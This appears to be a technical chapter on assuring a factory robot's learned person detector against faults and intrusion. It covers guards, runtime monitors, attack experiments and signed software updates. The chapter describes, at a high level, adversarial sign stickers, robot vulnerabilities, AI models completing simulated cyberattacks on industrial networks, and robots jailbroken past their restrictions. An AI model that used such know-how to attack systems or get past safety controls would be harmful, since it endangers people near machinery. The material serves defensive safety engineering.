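If the detector and the scanner both take their settings from the maintenance computer, an intruder who controls that computer can make the scanner fail whenever the detector misses someone. The robot then meets ten people an hour with neither protection working properly. One such hour in 2,500 years of operation would add as many double failures as independent faults cause over the whole period.

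Using different sensors from different suppliers reduces the risk that one accidental fault will affect both, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can reach both. The safety case therefore has to trace every route to each device, including the network, the update server, the signing keys and the technician's laptop. The maker could, for example, let the scanner accept new settings only through a cable while somebody turns a key on the robot. An intruder would then have to visit each robot in person to change those settings. The 2017 intrusion into a petrochemical plant's safety controllers showed that having a separate protective system isn't enough.

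Nesti and colleagues tried a less complete separation on a small rover. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, separated the learned controller from the safety functions. Only the controller's part had internet access. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety part used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to cap the speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and finally to stop the rover. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety part triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

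To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the learned controller's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres a second. The speed caps took effect several times, and the rover finished a 20-metre corridor course without an emergency stop. The result is encouraging, but the attack used an input the researchers had built for it and didn't tamper with the safety side.

The protection at the rover's sides is less convincing. Nesti and colleagues kept those safety zones narrow because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They argue that narrow zones are enough because the learned controller never commands more than 1 metre a second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover can reach about 3 metres a second, so an attacker could drive it faster than they did.

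The two sides also share a chip and the hypervisor, so a single flaw in either could make both sides fail. Nesti and colleagues prefer one computer because many autonomous machines have tight limits on size, weight and power. A robot that carries heavy loads probably has room for a second computer.

### Guards that also need learned perception

The scanner only has to detect whether something is there, but a driverless car's guard may need to know whether an object is a plastic bag or a child, and whether an approaching vehicle is in the same lane. If the guard gets this information from the car's main perception software, it will check each manoeuvre without accounting for any pedestrian the software misses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a serious problem for guards. A guard without learned perception may brake too often or too abruptly, but conventional methods can't assure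 a guard that uses it.

A simple guard may be enough at the last second, because a car can then do little except brake or swerve. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a conventional obstacle detector to override Baidu's Apollo driving software when Apollo has missed an obstacle and a collision is likely, after which the car abandons its journey. But forward collisions are only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

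Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to add layers. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in to keep the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system, on which the main safety claim depends. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because its job is to make disruptive shutdowns rarer. A car could have a learned safety system in the middle layer. For example, if the main software takes an object for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the safety system could change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. This is a good way to deal with false alarms, but it adds no assured protection against hazards that the last layer can't detect.

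Another option is to give the guard its own learned perception, with different sensors or training data. This probably helps, but nobody can say by how much, and combining several results can introduce new errors. In the 5.6 seconds before an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018, its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

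Bloomfield and Rushby also propose "micro-ODDs", narrow driving situations that each have their own guard. A guard for slow traffic might use radar and emergency braking, while a motorway guard could use cameras and conventional software to look further ahead and adjust the speed. The car needs a reliable way to recognise which situation it is in, because a mistake would select the wrong guard.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a guard can safely use the output of learned software. Co-author Lui Sha pioneered the original Simplex architecture. Their guard, a conventional lidar-based obstacle detector, would normally brake even for an obstacle in the next lane. With lane positions from the learned software, it can brake only for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest.

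The proof depends on which functions feed which, and so puts the common-cause problem in formal terms. The guard may use lane positions because these neither feed the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. It must not use anything the detector depends on, such as shared image processing, because one fault there could cause errors in both.

The guarantee covers only obstacle detector failures that occur while the lane positions are correct. In an invented example where both are wrong, a lane error leads to an unsafe action 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the guard 50% of the time. The paper's formulas then give a 55% chance of an unsafe action without a guard, 10% with a guard that ignores lane positions and 32.5% with a guard that uses them.

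In Bansal and colleagues' main test system, one neural network produces both the lane positions and the obstacle reports. They treat the two as independent because neither output feeds the other, but tampering with that network could corrupt both. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. It still holds if obstacles are moving away, but it would not cover people walking towards the factory robot.

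### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can also check the detector's inputs and slow the robot when they differ too much from the training pictures. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that an input can be unfamiliar even within the operational design domain (ODD). For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. For the robot, a child is outside the ODD, and a crouching adult is inside it but rare in the training data. A monitor that checks only the light level and the floor would not detect that either person is unfamiliar to the model.

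Familiar things can also look different when a camera blurs, its mounting vibrates or a model trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. This is called covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same.

Such a monitor will miss some unfamiliar inputs and flag some ordinary ones by mistake. Making it more sensitive reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. Both error rates also depend on the pictures used to test it. A monitor that flags every photograph of a cat may still fail to flag a crouching mechanic, so the maker should test it on pictures from the factory, including ones in which the detector is known to miss people.

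Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the encounters in which the detector misses someone and 1% of all the others. In 1,000 hours the robot has 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses someone in ten of them. The monitor flags nine of those ten and about 100 of the others. The rate of misses without a warning falls from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 10,000, but only about 8% of the alarms are for actual misses.

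False alarms are more of a problem if the monitor checks every picture separately. At ten pictures a second it checks 36,000 an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces 3.6 alarms an hour. If each one stops the robot for five minutes, the robot stands still for 18 minutes of every hour. The maker could require three suspicious pictures in a row, but the robot would travel another 0.3 metres while the monitor waited for the second and third. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres a second after the first alarm would probably be better, because a false alarm would then delay it by only a few seconds.

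The detector's own confidence score is an easier signal to use, but Nesti and colleagues warn that small malicious changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds information about the surroundings. In its example of a self-parking car, a fault tree traces a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions such as fog and darkness. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects through probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its training data. While the car drives, the Bayesian network uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

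The limits on each condition need careful review. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine them automatically from simulation results. In one printed example, the limits allow speeds up to about 44 kilometres an hour, exclude speeds between about 44 and 57, and allow higher speeds unless the rain is very heavy. There is no obvious physical reason for this pattern, and the simulations probably covered some speeds better than others.

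### Advice for industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. They sort possible uses of AI by the Purdue model, which divides a plant into levels from the machinery up to the business offices.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
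|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows with language models and AI agents, and detecting threats |

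Large language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies say these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, because they can generate plausible but false information.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work. Its example business case is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of cutting downtime by 25%. BP and several companies that sell security products contributed to the document. It is useful as a list of things to consider, but it can't be cited in a safety case as evidence that a particular plant is safe.

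The agencies advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when a model's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough, but leave the numbers to them. For the robot, a useful measure, of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators, would be how often the scanner triggers for a person the detector hasn't reported. At the expected miss rate, this happens about once in 100 hours. If it happened five times in 100 hours, the robot could switch to running at 0.5 metres a second under the scanner alone. Chance would produce five or more such events in about 0.4% of 100-hour periods, so a fleet of 100 robots would have roughly 15 false alarms a year.

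A threshold is useful only if the plant can run without the AI. The agencies therefore want owners' safety and incident procedures to include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and they recommend involving people in important decisions.

The agencies also prefer that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access to the OT network. For example, the robot's maker might want pictures from the factory to improve the detector. If the factory sends them over a one-way link, an intruder in the maker's systems can't use that link to reach the robots. But the factory still has to receive the improved detector, and the update channel could also give an intruder access to the scanner.

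## Attack experiments

In an attack experiment, skilled, paid testers try to defeat a protection under agreed conditions and record how far they get. This is the most direct way to find out whether an intruder in the update channel could reach the robot's scanner.

The maker learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one. The robot's safety case includes the claim that nobody without authority can change the scanner's trigger distance. If an unauthorised tester changes it once, that claim is false, even if many testers failed before her. If she fails, the maker learns only that she did not manage it with the time and access she had.

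The maker can learn more from a failed attack by first planting weaknesses in a spare robot and counting how many the testers find. If they find eight out of ten, for example, they have about a 20% chance of missing another weakness of the same kind. Finding nothing in the robot under test is then about five times as likely if it has no such weakness as if it has one. These figures don't apply to kinds of weakness that nobody thought to plant.

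### What a report must state

An assessor can use an attack report as evidence only if it is detailed enough to show which claim it affects. The entries here are invented.

| Item | Entry for the robot | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Detector 4.1, motor software 2.7, scanner settings of 3 March | The robots on the factory floor may run something else |
| Access | A connection to the factory network, no passwords, no drawings | An attacker may start with more |
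| Effort | Two testers for five days, with AI tools | A failure after an hour means little |
| Success rate | Trigger distance changed in four of five attempts | An attack that works rarely may still be worth repeating |
| Physical consequence | Robot hit a dummy at 1.2 metres a second | Getting into a computer doesn't always endanger anyone |
| Retest after the fix | Same attack failed five times on motor software 2.8 | A fix may not work, or may open another route |

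Security specialists call the thing under test the "target of evaluation". *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) includes in this target the AI model, its data pipeline, its interfaces and its operating environment. The framework is still conceptual, but drawing this boundary is useful because a report on a robot's detector, for example, does not cover the maintenance computer that can replace the detector.

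### Signs and sensor signals

Since 2017, researchers have shown that stickers on a road sign can make recognition software miss the sign, and that a printed poster can make it detect a sign that isn't there. Most of them tested academic software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the stickers against the sign recognition in cars sold to the public.

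Researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The cars' software is secret, so they designed stickers to defeat two publicly available types of AI model and tested whether the stickers also worked on the cars. They used three published attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, AI model, car and sign. They tested each combination three times in a rooftop car park, in sunshine, at 5 mph.

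Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar software. Laboratory results were also a poor predictor of which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, and the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that did.

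By the zero-failure bound, an attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, so the low average is more reliable than any single zero in the results.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from a car that remembers, a sticker must therefore work every time the car could recognise the sign, while a poster of a false sign has to work only once. If the car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance keeps the sign hidden throughout only 35% of the time. A poster that works 10% of the time at each chance makes the car recognise a false sign 65% of the time.

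Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car without memory resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the car that two attacks defeated had memory.

The experiment also didn't measure physical consequences. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so the results don't show how the driver or the brakes would have responded. A safety case for a driver-assistance system could cite the two successful attacks as evidence against a claim that the system recognises stop signs, but it would need another test to show what happens at the junction.

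The robot could use a similar memory, staying at 0.5 metres a second for several seconds after the detector last registered a person. A pattern that hid the person only now and then would then have little effect. Because people move, the robot couldn't rely on a stored position as a car does with a sign. A pattern that hid its wearer from the start would still work.

Wang and colleagues also cite experiments that attacked sensors directly by spoofing or jamming cameras, lidar and radar. The robot's scanner has no trained software that a printed pattern could fool, but it relies on reflected laser light. A false reflection close to the robot would only stop it, whereas suppressing the reflection from a person would remove the protection on which most of the robot's case depends. Testers should therefore spend more of their time trying to suppress reflections than trying to fake them.

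### Robots on the market

People who assess commercial robots usually look for ways to break into the computers rather than ways to fool the camera. Several assessments in 2025 covered robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examined the hardware and software of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The robot kept connections open to outside servers and sent them sensor and status data without the user's explicit consent. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, the data included joint positions, battery status and recurrent audio recordings. In a factory, sending this data would mainly breach confidentiality and would not directly cause injury.

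A weakness in the Bluetooth interface used to set up the robots is more relevant to safety. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes it as a critical command-injection vulnerability, meaning the robot can execute text it should have treated as data. It affects the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. An attacker who can run commands on a robot's computer may be able to move its limbs, but a safety case would need a test of whether this works with the robot's own protections switched on.

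A successful attack on one product may also work on others with the same weakness, which in one case affected five products. The survey treats findings about the G1 as directly relevant to Unitree's four-legged robots because they share firmware, Bluetooth set-up and cloud services. A failed attack on the G1 would be weaker evidence about the four-legged Go2, which might still have a fault in the parts that the two don't share.

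The survey also mentions serious vulnerabilities in another maker's robot, which military forces use for perimeter security and reconnaissance. These were disclosed in October 2025. The survey compares six platforms and finds their security very uneven, with Boston Dynamics' Spot widely treated as the benchmark. That reputation might help a factory choose a supplier, but it isn't a test result.

Some of the Unitree weaknesses are listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, so an owner can look them up. The owner then needs to know whether the robots on site have been fixed. A maker's announcement of a fix is a claim that can be tested by repeating the original attack on the updated version.

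### Robot arms under disturbance

Vision-language-action (VLA) models can also control robot arms, and researchers have begun to measure how well they perform when part of the task changes. Most of these tests measure robustness, using disturbances chosen to represent ordinary variation rather than the worst case an attacker would look for.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven aspects of a standard set of simulated tasks, including the camera position, the lighting and the robot arm's starting position. Modest changes reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect because the models tended to ignore them completely. A model that ignores instructions is harder to mislead with a malicious one, but it might also ignore a warning.

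*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models and found that under disturbance they kept between 50% and 65% of their undisturbed success rate. Hiding part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of the undisturbed rate. Delayed movements reduced it to 48%, and distracting objects to 78%. The disturbances also changed the models' ranking. AVA-VLA scored 95% and CogACT 94% in undisturbed tests, but under disturbance AVA-VLA scored 50% and CogACT 58%.

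Training a model to tolerate disturbances can provide limited protection. *RobustVLA* (2025) compares one such model with several alternatives under 17 kinds of disturbance. The best result in the comparison was about 80% with adversarially worded instructions and about 45% with a bias added to the arm's movements.

These percentages are not injury rates. A robot arm can fail its task harmlessly by freezing halfway, or may complete it after swinging past someone's head. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how the robot behaves under disturbance as well as whether it finishes the task. For a safety case, the obvious measurements would be the arm's speed and its distance from people.

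Researchers have also talked robots controlled by language models past their restrictions, so a safety case shouldn't count such restrictions as independent protection.

### Why results expire

A failed attack becomes weaker evidence that a robot is secure as attackers improve, even if the robot hasn't changed. The clearest recent examples come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses "ranges", simulated networks that a model must break through in many steps.

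| Range | Model and date of result (2026) | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Newer version of the same model, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Newer version of the same model, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
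| | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI warned against taking this as evidence that the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version had completed the range by May. A safety case that cited the April result would have been out of date within weeks. The two versions also had the same name, so an attack report should identify the exact version of any AI tool the testers used.

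An attacker who succeeds in only three of ten attempts can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. This assumes that nobody notices the failures. Neither of the two earlier ranges had active defenders, and in both the model started with access to the network.

Zero Energy was harder, with strong security controls and no planted route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the run counts and a set-up error that gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and one important Windows protection was off. GPT-6.2 Astra took a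 median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The target was an office network, so the result doesn't show that the model could have moved a machine.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells security services, ran tests closer to factory conditions, in a laboratory with real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run they went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes another test in which a model gained administrator rights over the arm, mapped its protection zones and movement limits, and moved it. People had to approve each exploit and each physical action.

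The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but more slowly. Some simple protections worked. For example, a local control setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor.

Other results are less alarming. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another, but succeeded only with heavy expert help and more than $500 of AI use in the final stage, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found in June that AI attackers were still far from reliable and that their results varied greatly between runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not defeat the "fully hardened" ones. AISI and Irregular tested different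 targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

The easy attacks alone make the robot's ratings of attack effort out of date. AI reduces the skill and time an attacker needs to get from the factory network to the maintenance computer, especially if that computer has a shared password. AI helps little with tilting the scanner, which a person still has to do by hand with a spanner. The maker should therefore lower the effort ratings for network attacks first.

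Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and no provider can cut off an attacker who runs one privately. But Haigh said the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

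The maker would do better to repeat the attacks with each software release and whenever a much more capable model appears than to give attack reports a fixed expiry date. A fixed date would be easy to administer but rather arbitrary. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. AI may also make the repeats cheaper, although a maker using a model with its safeguards on may not get the performance that AISI measured.

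### One attack on the robot

Suppose a tester starts with only a connection to the factory network. She gets into the maintenance computer with the shared password, installs a detector that ignores people, and raises the robot's top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres a second. She also tries to shorten the scanner's trigger distance but fails, because the maker has already set it to 2.5 metres and made changing it require a cable and a key.

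| Claim | After the attack |
|---|---|
| Network: nobody without authority can command the motors or change settings | Removed |
| Updates: each robot runs the software that the engineers tested | Removed |
| Detector: it reports people early enough for the robot to slow down | Removed |
| Scanner: it stops the robot before it reaches a person | Stands for people standing still, but not for people walking towards the robot |
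| Override: the supervisor can stop the robot | Stands if the wireless stop has its own circuit to cut the motor power |

The scanner claim partly fails even without tampering. At 2 metres a second, the robot needs about 1.73 metres to stop. Even if it travels another 0.2 metres between readings, it stops more than half a metre short of a person standing still. But for somebody walking towards it at 1 metre a second, the scanner would have to trigger at almost 3.6 metres, and with the present setting the robot could hit them at about 1 metre a second. The tester should also drive the robot at a moving dummy, because she might miss this problem if she stopped once the scanner had blocked her command.

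A signature check on the robot would have rejected the false detector, and two of the claims would still hold. The scanner claim might not, because the top speed may be a setting rather than part of the signed software. A separate speed limiter that takes no input from the network would restore the scanner claim for people who are walking. Changing the shared password is also necessary, but if the tester then fails to get in, this would show only that she can no longer use that route. Supporting the network claim would still require a new search for other routes.

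## Secure software updates

Once a tester has broken into the maintenance computer, the robot's maker has to choose between releasing a patch quickly and having test results that apply to the software in use. Suppose the full set of tests takes three weeks. If the maker releases the patch today, people will share the aisle with robots running software that hasn't been fully tested, but waiting for the tests leaves the robots with a known weakness for three weeks.

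The factory could also protect the robots temporarily by disconnecting the maintenance computer from the network and having a technician visit each robot until the engineers finish the tests. This is tedious, but it blocks the known attack route without changing the robots' software.

### Authentic and safe

The safety argument for the robot includes the claim that each robot runs the software that the engineers tested. It is easy to confuse the claim that an update is authentic, meaning it came from the maker and nobody altered it on the way, with the claim that the robot is still safe with the update installed.

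A digital signature is evidence only of an update's authenticity. The maker calculates the signature from the update file with a secret key, and the robot checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single character in the file, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but that person may have stolen the key, or may be an engineer who approved a faulty detector.

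An update to the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, shows that an authorised update can be unsafe. The Drive's *Jeep issues emergency recall for OTA bricked Wrangler 4xes* reports that in October 2025 the car's maker, FCA US, sent out an over-the-air update meant to patch the telematics system, which handles the car's wireless connections. Some cars then reportedly lost drive power. One owner told The Drive that she could not leave her neighbourhood without her car losing drive power.

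FCA US described the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Incomplete communication between the telematics module and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset, which could cut drive power without warning on the road. The company left the entry for the cause blank, and NHTSA's reply, *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), attributes the problem only to "a software error" in the update. Neither document identifies the mistake in programming or testing that let the error through.

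FCA US began receiving complaints on 10 October. By 14 October it had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the problem, but no warranty claims. That day the American regulator called about more than 200 complaints it had received, and FCA US opened an investigation. As of 15 October the company knew of no related accidents or injuries. On 16 October it decided that there was a safety defect and recalled 24,238 vehicles.

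The company says it stopped the power losses by changing a "backend policy", probably a setting on its servers. In its *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA US also told dealers to stop selling the affected cars. It was still developing a permanent repair when it posted interim letters to owners on 20 November, according to ItsRecalled's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe recalled over injury risk*.

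None of these records mentions an intruder, and better signatures would not have helped. A patch for the wireless connection affected the drive, so engineers can't safely limit their tests to the part they changed. Good update records later helped FCA US work out which cars to recall.

### How Uptane delivers an update

Uptane is a framework for delivering software securely to road vehicles. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems made car makers choose between keeping signing keys on a connected server and keeping them on a disconnected device. With keys on a server, a maker can prepare a different set of updates for each car on demand, but an intruder in the server can use the keys too. Keys on a disconnected device are much harder to steal, but it is impractical to retrieve them every time a car requests software.

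Uptane divides update signing between two repositories. The image repository holds signed information about every available update, and its keys stay offline. The director repository uses online keys to sign instructions for what each car should install. The car's main computer accepts software only if the information about it from both repositories matches.

Each repository divides its signing among four roles, which the Uptane standard defines.

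- Root signs the list of public keys for all the roles and can revoke a stolen one.
- Targets signs the details of each image (a software file), including its size and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents.
- Snapshot signs a record of which images the repository released at the same time.
- Timestamp signs a short notice of whether there is anything new.

An update then goes through these steps.

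1. Each computer in the car signs a report of its current software with its own key, and the main computer sends the reports to the director. An intruder who controls one computer can't forge the reports of the others.
2. The director signs a list of images for that car and names the computer that should receive each one. This stops somebody from sending genuine engine software to the brake computer.
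3. The main computer gets the current time from a trusted source and rejects any signed information that has expired. This defeats a freeze attack, in which an intruder keeps showing the car last year's information so that it never learns of a patch.
4. The main computer checks the signatures and version numbers from both repositories. It rejects any number lower than one it has already accepted, which stops an attacker from replaying an old release.
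5. It checks the Snapshot record, which stops an attacker from mixing information from different releases.
6. It compares the director's list with the image repository's details. An intruder who has stolen only the director's online keys can't get new malicious software past this comparison.
7. It downloads the image and checks the size and hash. This catches tampering on the way, and the size limit stops an endless download from filling the memory.
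8. The secondary computers, such as the one for the brakes, check the image again before they install it. They can then reject malicious software from a main computer that an intruder controls.

The checks in the last step depend on the computer. Uptane requires every main computer to do full verification, which covers both repositories. Secondary computers that receive over-the-air updates must do at least partial verification, which relies on the director's signed list. Computers that can't verify anything must not receive over-the-air updates. An attacker who controls the main computer and has the director's keys could deceive a computer that does only partial verification, so a car maker should use full verification for brakes and steering where the hardware allows it.

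A computer's clock is another weak point. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that if the clock runs too far ahead, the computer may be unable to receive the latest updates, because valid information looks expired. An attacker who can change the clock could block a patch without breaking any signature.

Even with full verification, an intruder who steals the director keys can withhold patches or choose a combination of genuine images that nobody has tested together. For example, a new detector could send speed commands that the old motor software misinterprets, even though both images are genuine. The safety case therefore needs to list approved combinations as well as approved files, and the robot should check the combination before it moves.

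### Old versions and the way back

An attacker may install an old version of the software instead of forging a new one, because the old version has the maker's signature and a known weakness. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity, includes this kind of downgrade among the threats that makers must consider. Makers can guard against it by programming a robot to store a minimum version number and reject anything lower.

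But the maker also needs to be able to undo a bad release. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, says the companion regulation on software updates, No. 156, requires that the previous version can be restored after a failed update. Restoring it conflicts with security when that version is the vulnerable one.

Suppose version 4.1 of the robot's detector software has a weakness in the program that decodes camera images. The maker releases 4.2, which repairs the decoder and includes a retrained detector. If 4.2 misses more people than 4.1 did, returning to 4.1 restores the weakness, but staying on 4.2 endangers people in the aisle. The maker could avoid this by first releasing 4.1.1, with the old detector and the repaired decoder, and then releasing the retrained detector separately as 4.2. The robots could then return from 4.2 to 4.1.1 without losing the repair.

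The maker also has to choose when to raise the minimum version. This is one workable sequence.

1. The robot installs 4.1.1 in a spare part of its memory and keeps 4.1. The minimum stays at 4.1.
2. The robot restarts while it is parked, then checks the camera, the detector, the speed commands and the brakes. If anything fails, it returns to 4.1 and reports the failure.
3. After a day of normal work, the robot raises the minimum to 4.1.1 and refuses 4.1 from then on.
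4. When 4.2 arrives, the robot keeps 4.1.1 beside it. The minimum stays at 4.1.1 until the maker has enough results from the whole fleet.

The vulnerable version remains available for the first day, and an attacker could try to keep it available for longer by interrupting every installation. The robot should therefore stop work and call a technician after a few failed installations in a row. A maker that raises the minimum accepted version too soon can still restore the old detector, but more slowly. It can combine the old detector with the current repairs, test the result and sign it as version 4.3, which the robots will accept because the number is higher.

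When no earlier version is acceptable, the robot can run at 0.5 metres a second under the scanner alone while the engineers prepare another release, provided the fault doesn't affect the speed limit.

### Retraining the robot's detector

A change-impact analysis traces which claims a change could affect, so that engineers know which evidence to renew. Suppose version 4.2 was made by training the detector on 20,000 extra pictures of crouching people. Version 4.1.1 keeps the robot's original miss rates. Those rates and the ones for 4.2 are invented.

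| Encounters in a year | Misses with 4.1.1 | Misses with 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 39,600 with people walking or standing | 20 (one in 2,000) | 32 (one in 1,250) |
| 400 with people crouching | 20 (one in 20) | 4 (one in 100) |
| All 40,000 | 40 | 36 |

The retrained detector misses 10% fewer people overall, but 60% more of those who are walking or standing. With the scanner's trigger distance at 2.5 metres, the robot stops at least 1.3 metres short of somebody crouching still, even if the detector misses them, but in the worst case there is no margin for somebody walking towards it at 1 metre a second. Version 4.2 therefore improves detection of people the scanner already protects well and worsens it for people the scanner protects less, so the maker should probably reject it even though it misses fewer people overall.

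Engineers can find this out before release by running both versions on the same stored pictures and examining each person that only the new version misses. They need many pictures, because in 10,000 encounters with people walking or standing, they would expect about five misses from the old version and eight from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. In 99,000 encounters, they would expect about 50 and 79, a difference much less likely to be chance.

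If a later version passes this comparison, the engineers still have to go through the rest of the safety case.

| Claim or assumption | Effect of retraining | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports people in time | Old miss rates no longer apply | Miss rates by posture, clothing and light, simulated encounters, and timing on the robot's own computer |
| The scanner stops the robot | None, if its settings and the brakes are unchanged | A check of the stored trigger distance and a short braking test |
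| The scanner rarely misses the same people as the detector | The new detector may miss different people | A fresh count of people whom both devices miss |
| The runtime monitor recognises unfamiliar pictures | More kinds of picture are now familiar | New alarm limits and false-alarm rates |
| Nobody without authority can change the robot | New training pictures and software libraries come from outside | Records of who supplied them, and repeated attacks on the camera |
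| Each robot runs tested software | The approved combination has changed | A signed list and a version report from every robot |
| The supervisor can stop the robot | Possibly none, unless the robot slows or stops in new situations | A review of the supervisor's instructions and a test of the stop control |

After a detector update, the assumption about how often the detector and the scanner miss the same person is easy to overlook, because the scanner hasn't changed. The maker may have spent months collecting cases in which the old detector missed someone and the scanner detected them. If the new detector misses people in dark overalls instead of people crouching, those cases are weak evidence about how often both devices will fail together.

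### Releasing in stages

Tests before release won't cover everything, so the maker should send the new version to a few robots first. The maker can start with shadow operation, in which the new detector runs on working robots but doesn't control their speed, and engineers compare its output with the old version's. This is safe if the robot's computer can run both detectors without delaying the one in control, but it can't show how the robot would move under the new detector.

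A maker with 200 robots in several factories might run an update in shadow operation first, then use it on two robots, then ten, then the rest. One measure to watch is how often the scanner triggers for a person the detector hasn't reported, normally about once in 100 hours.

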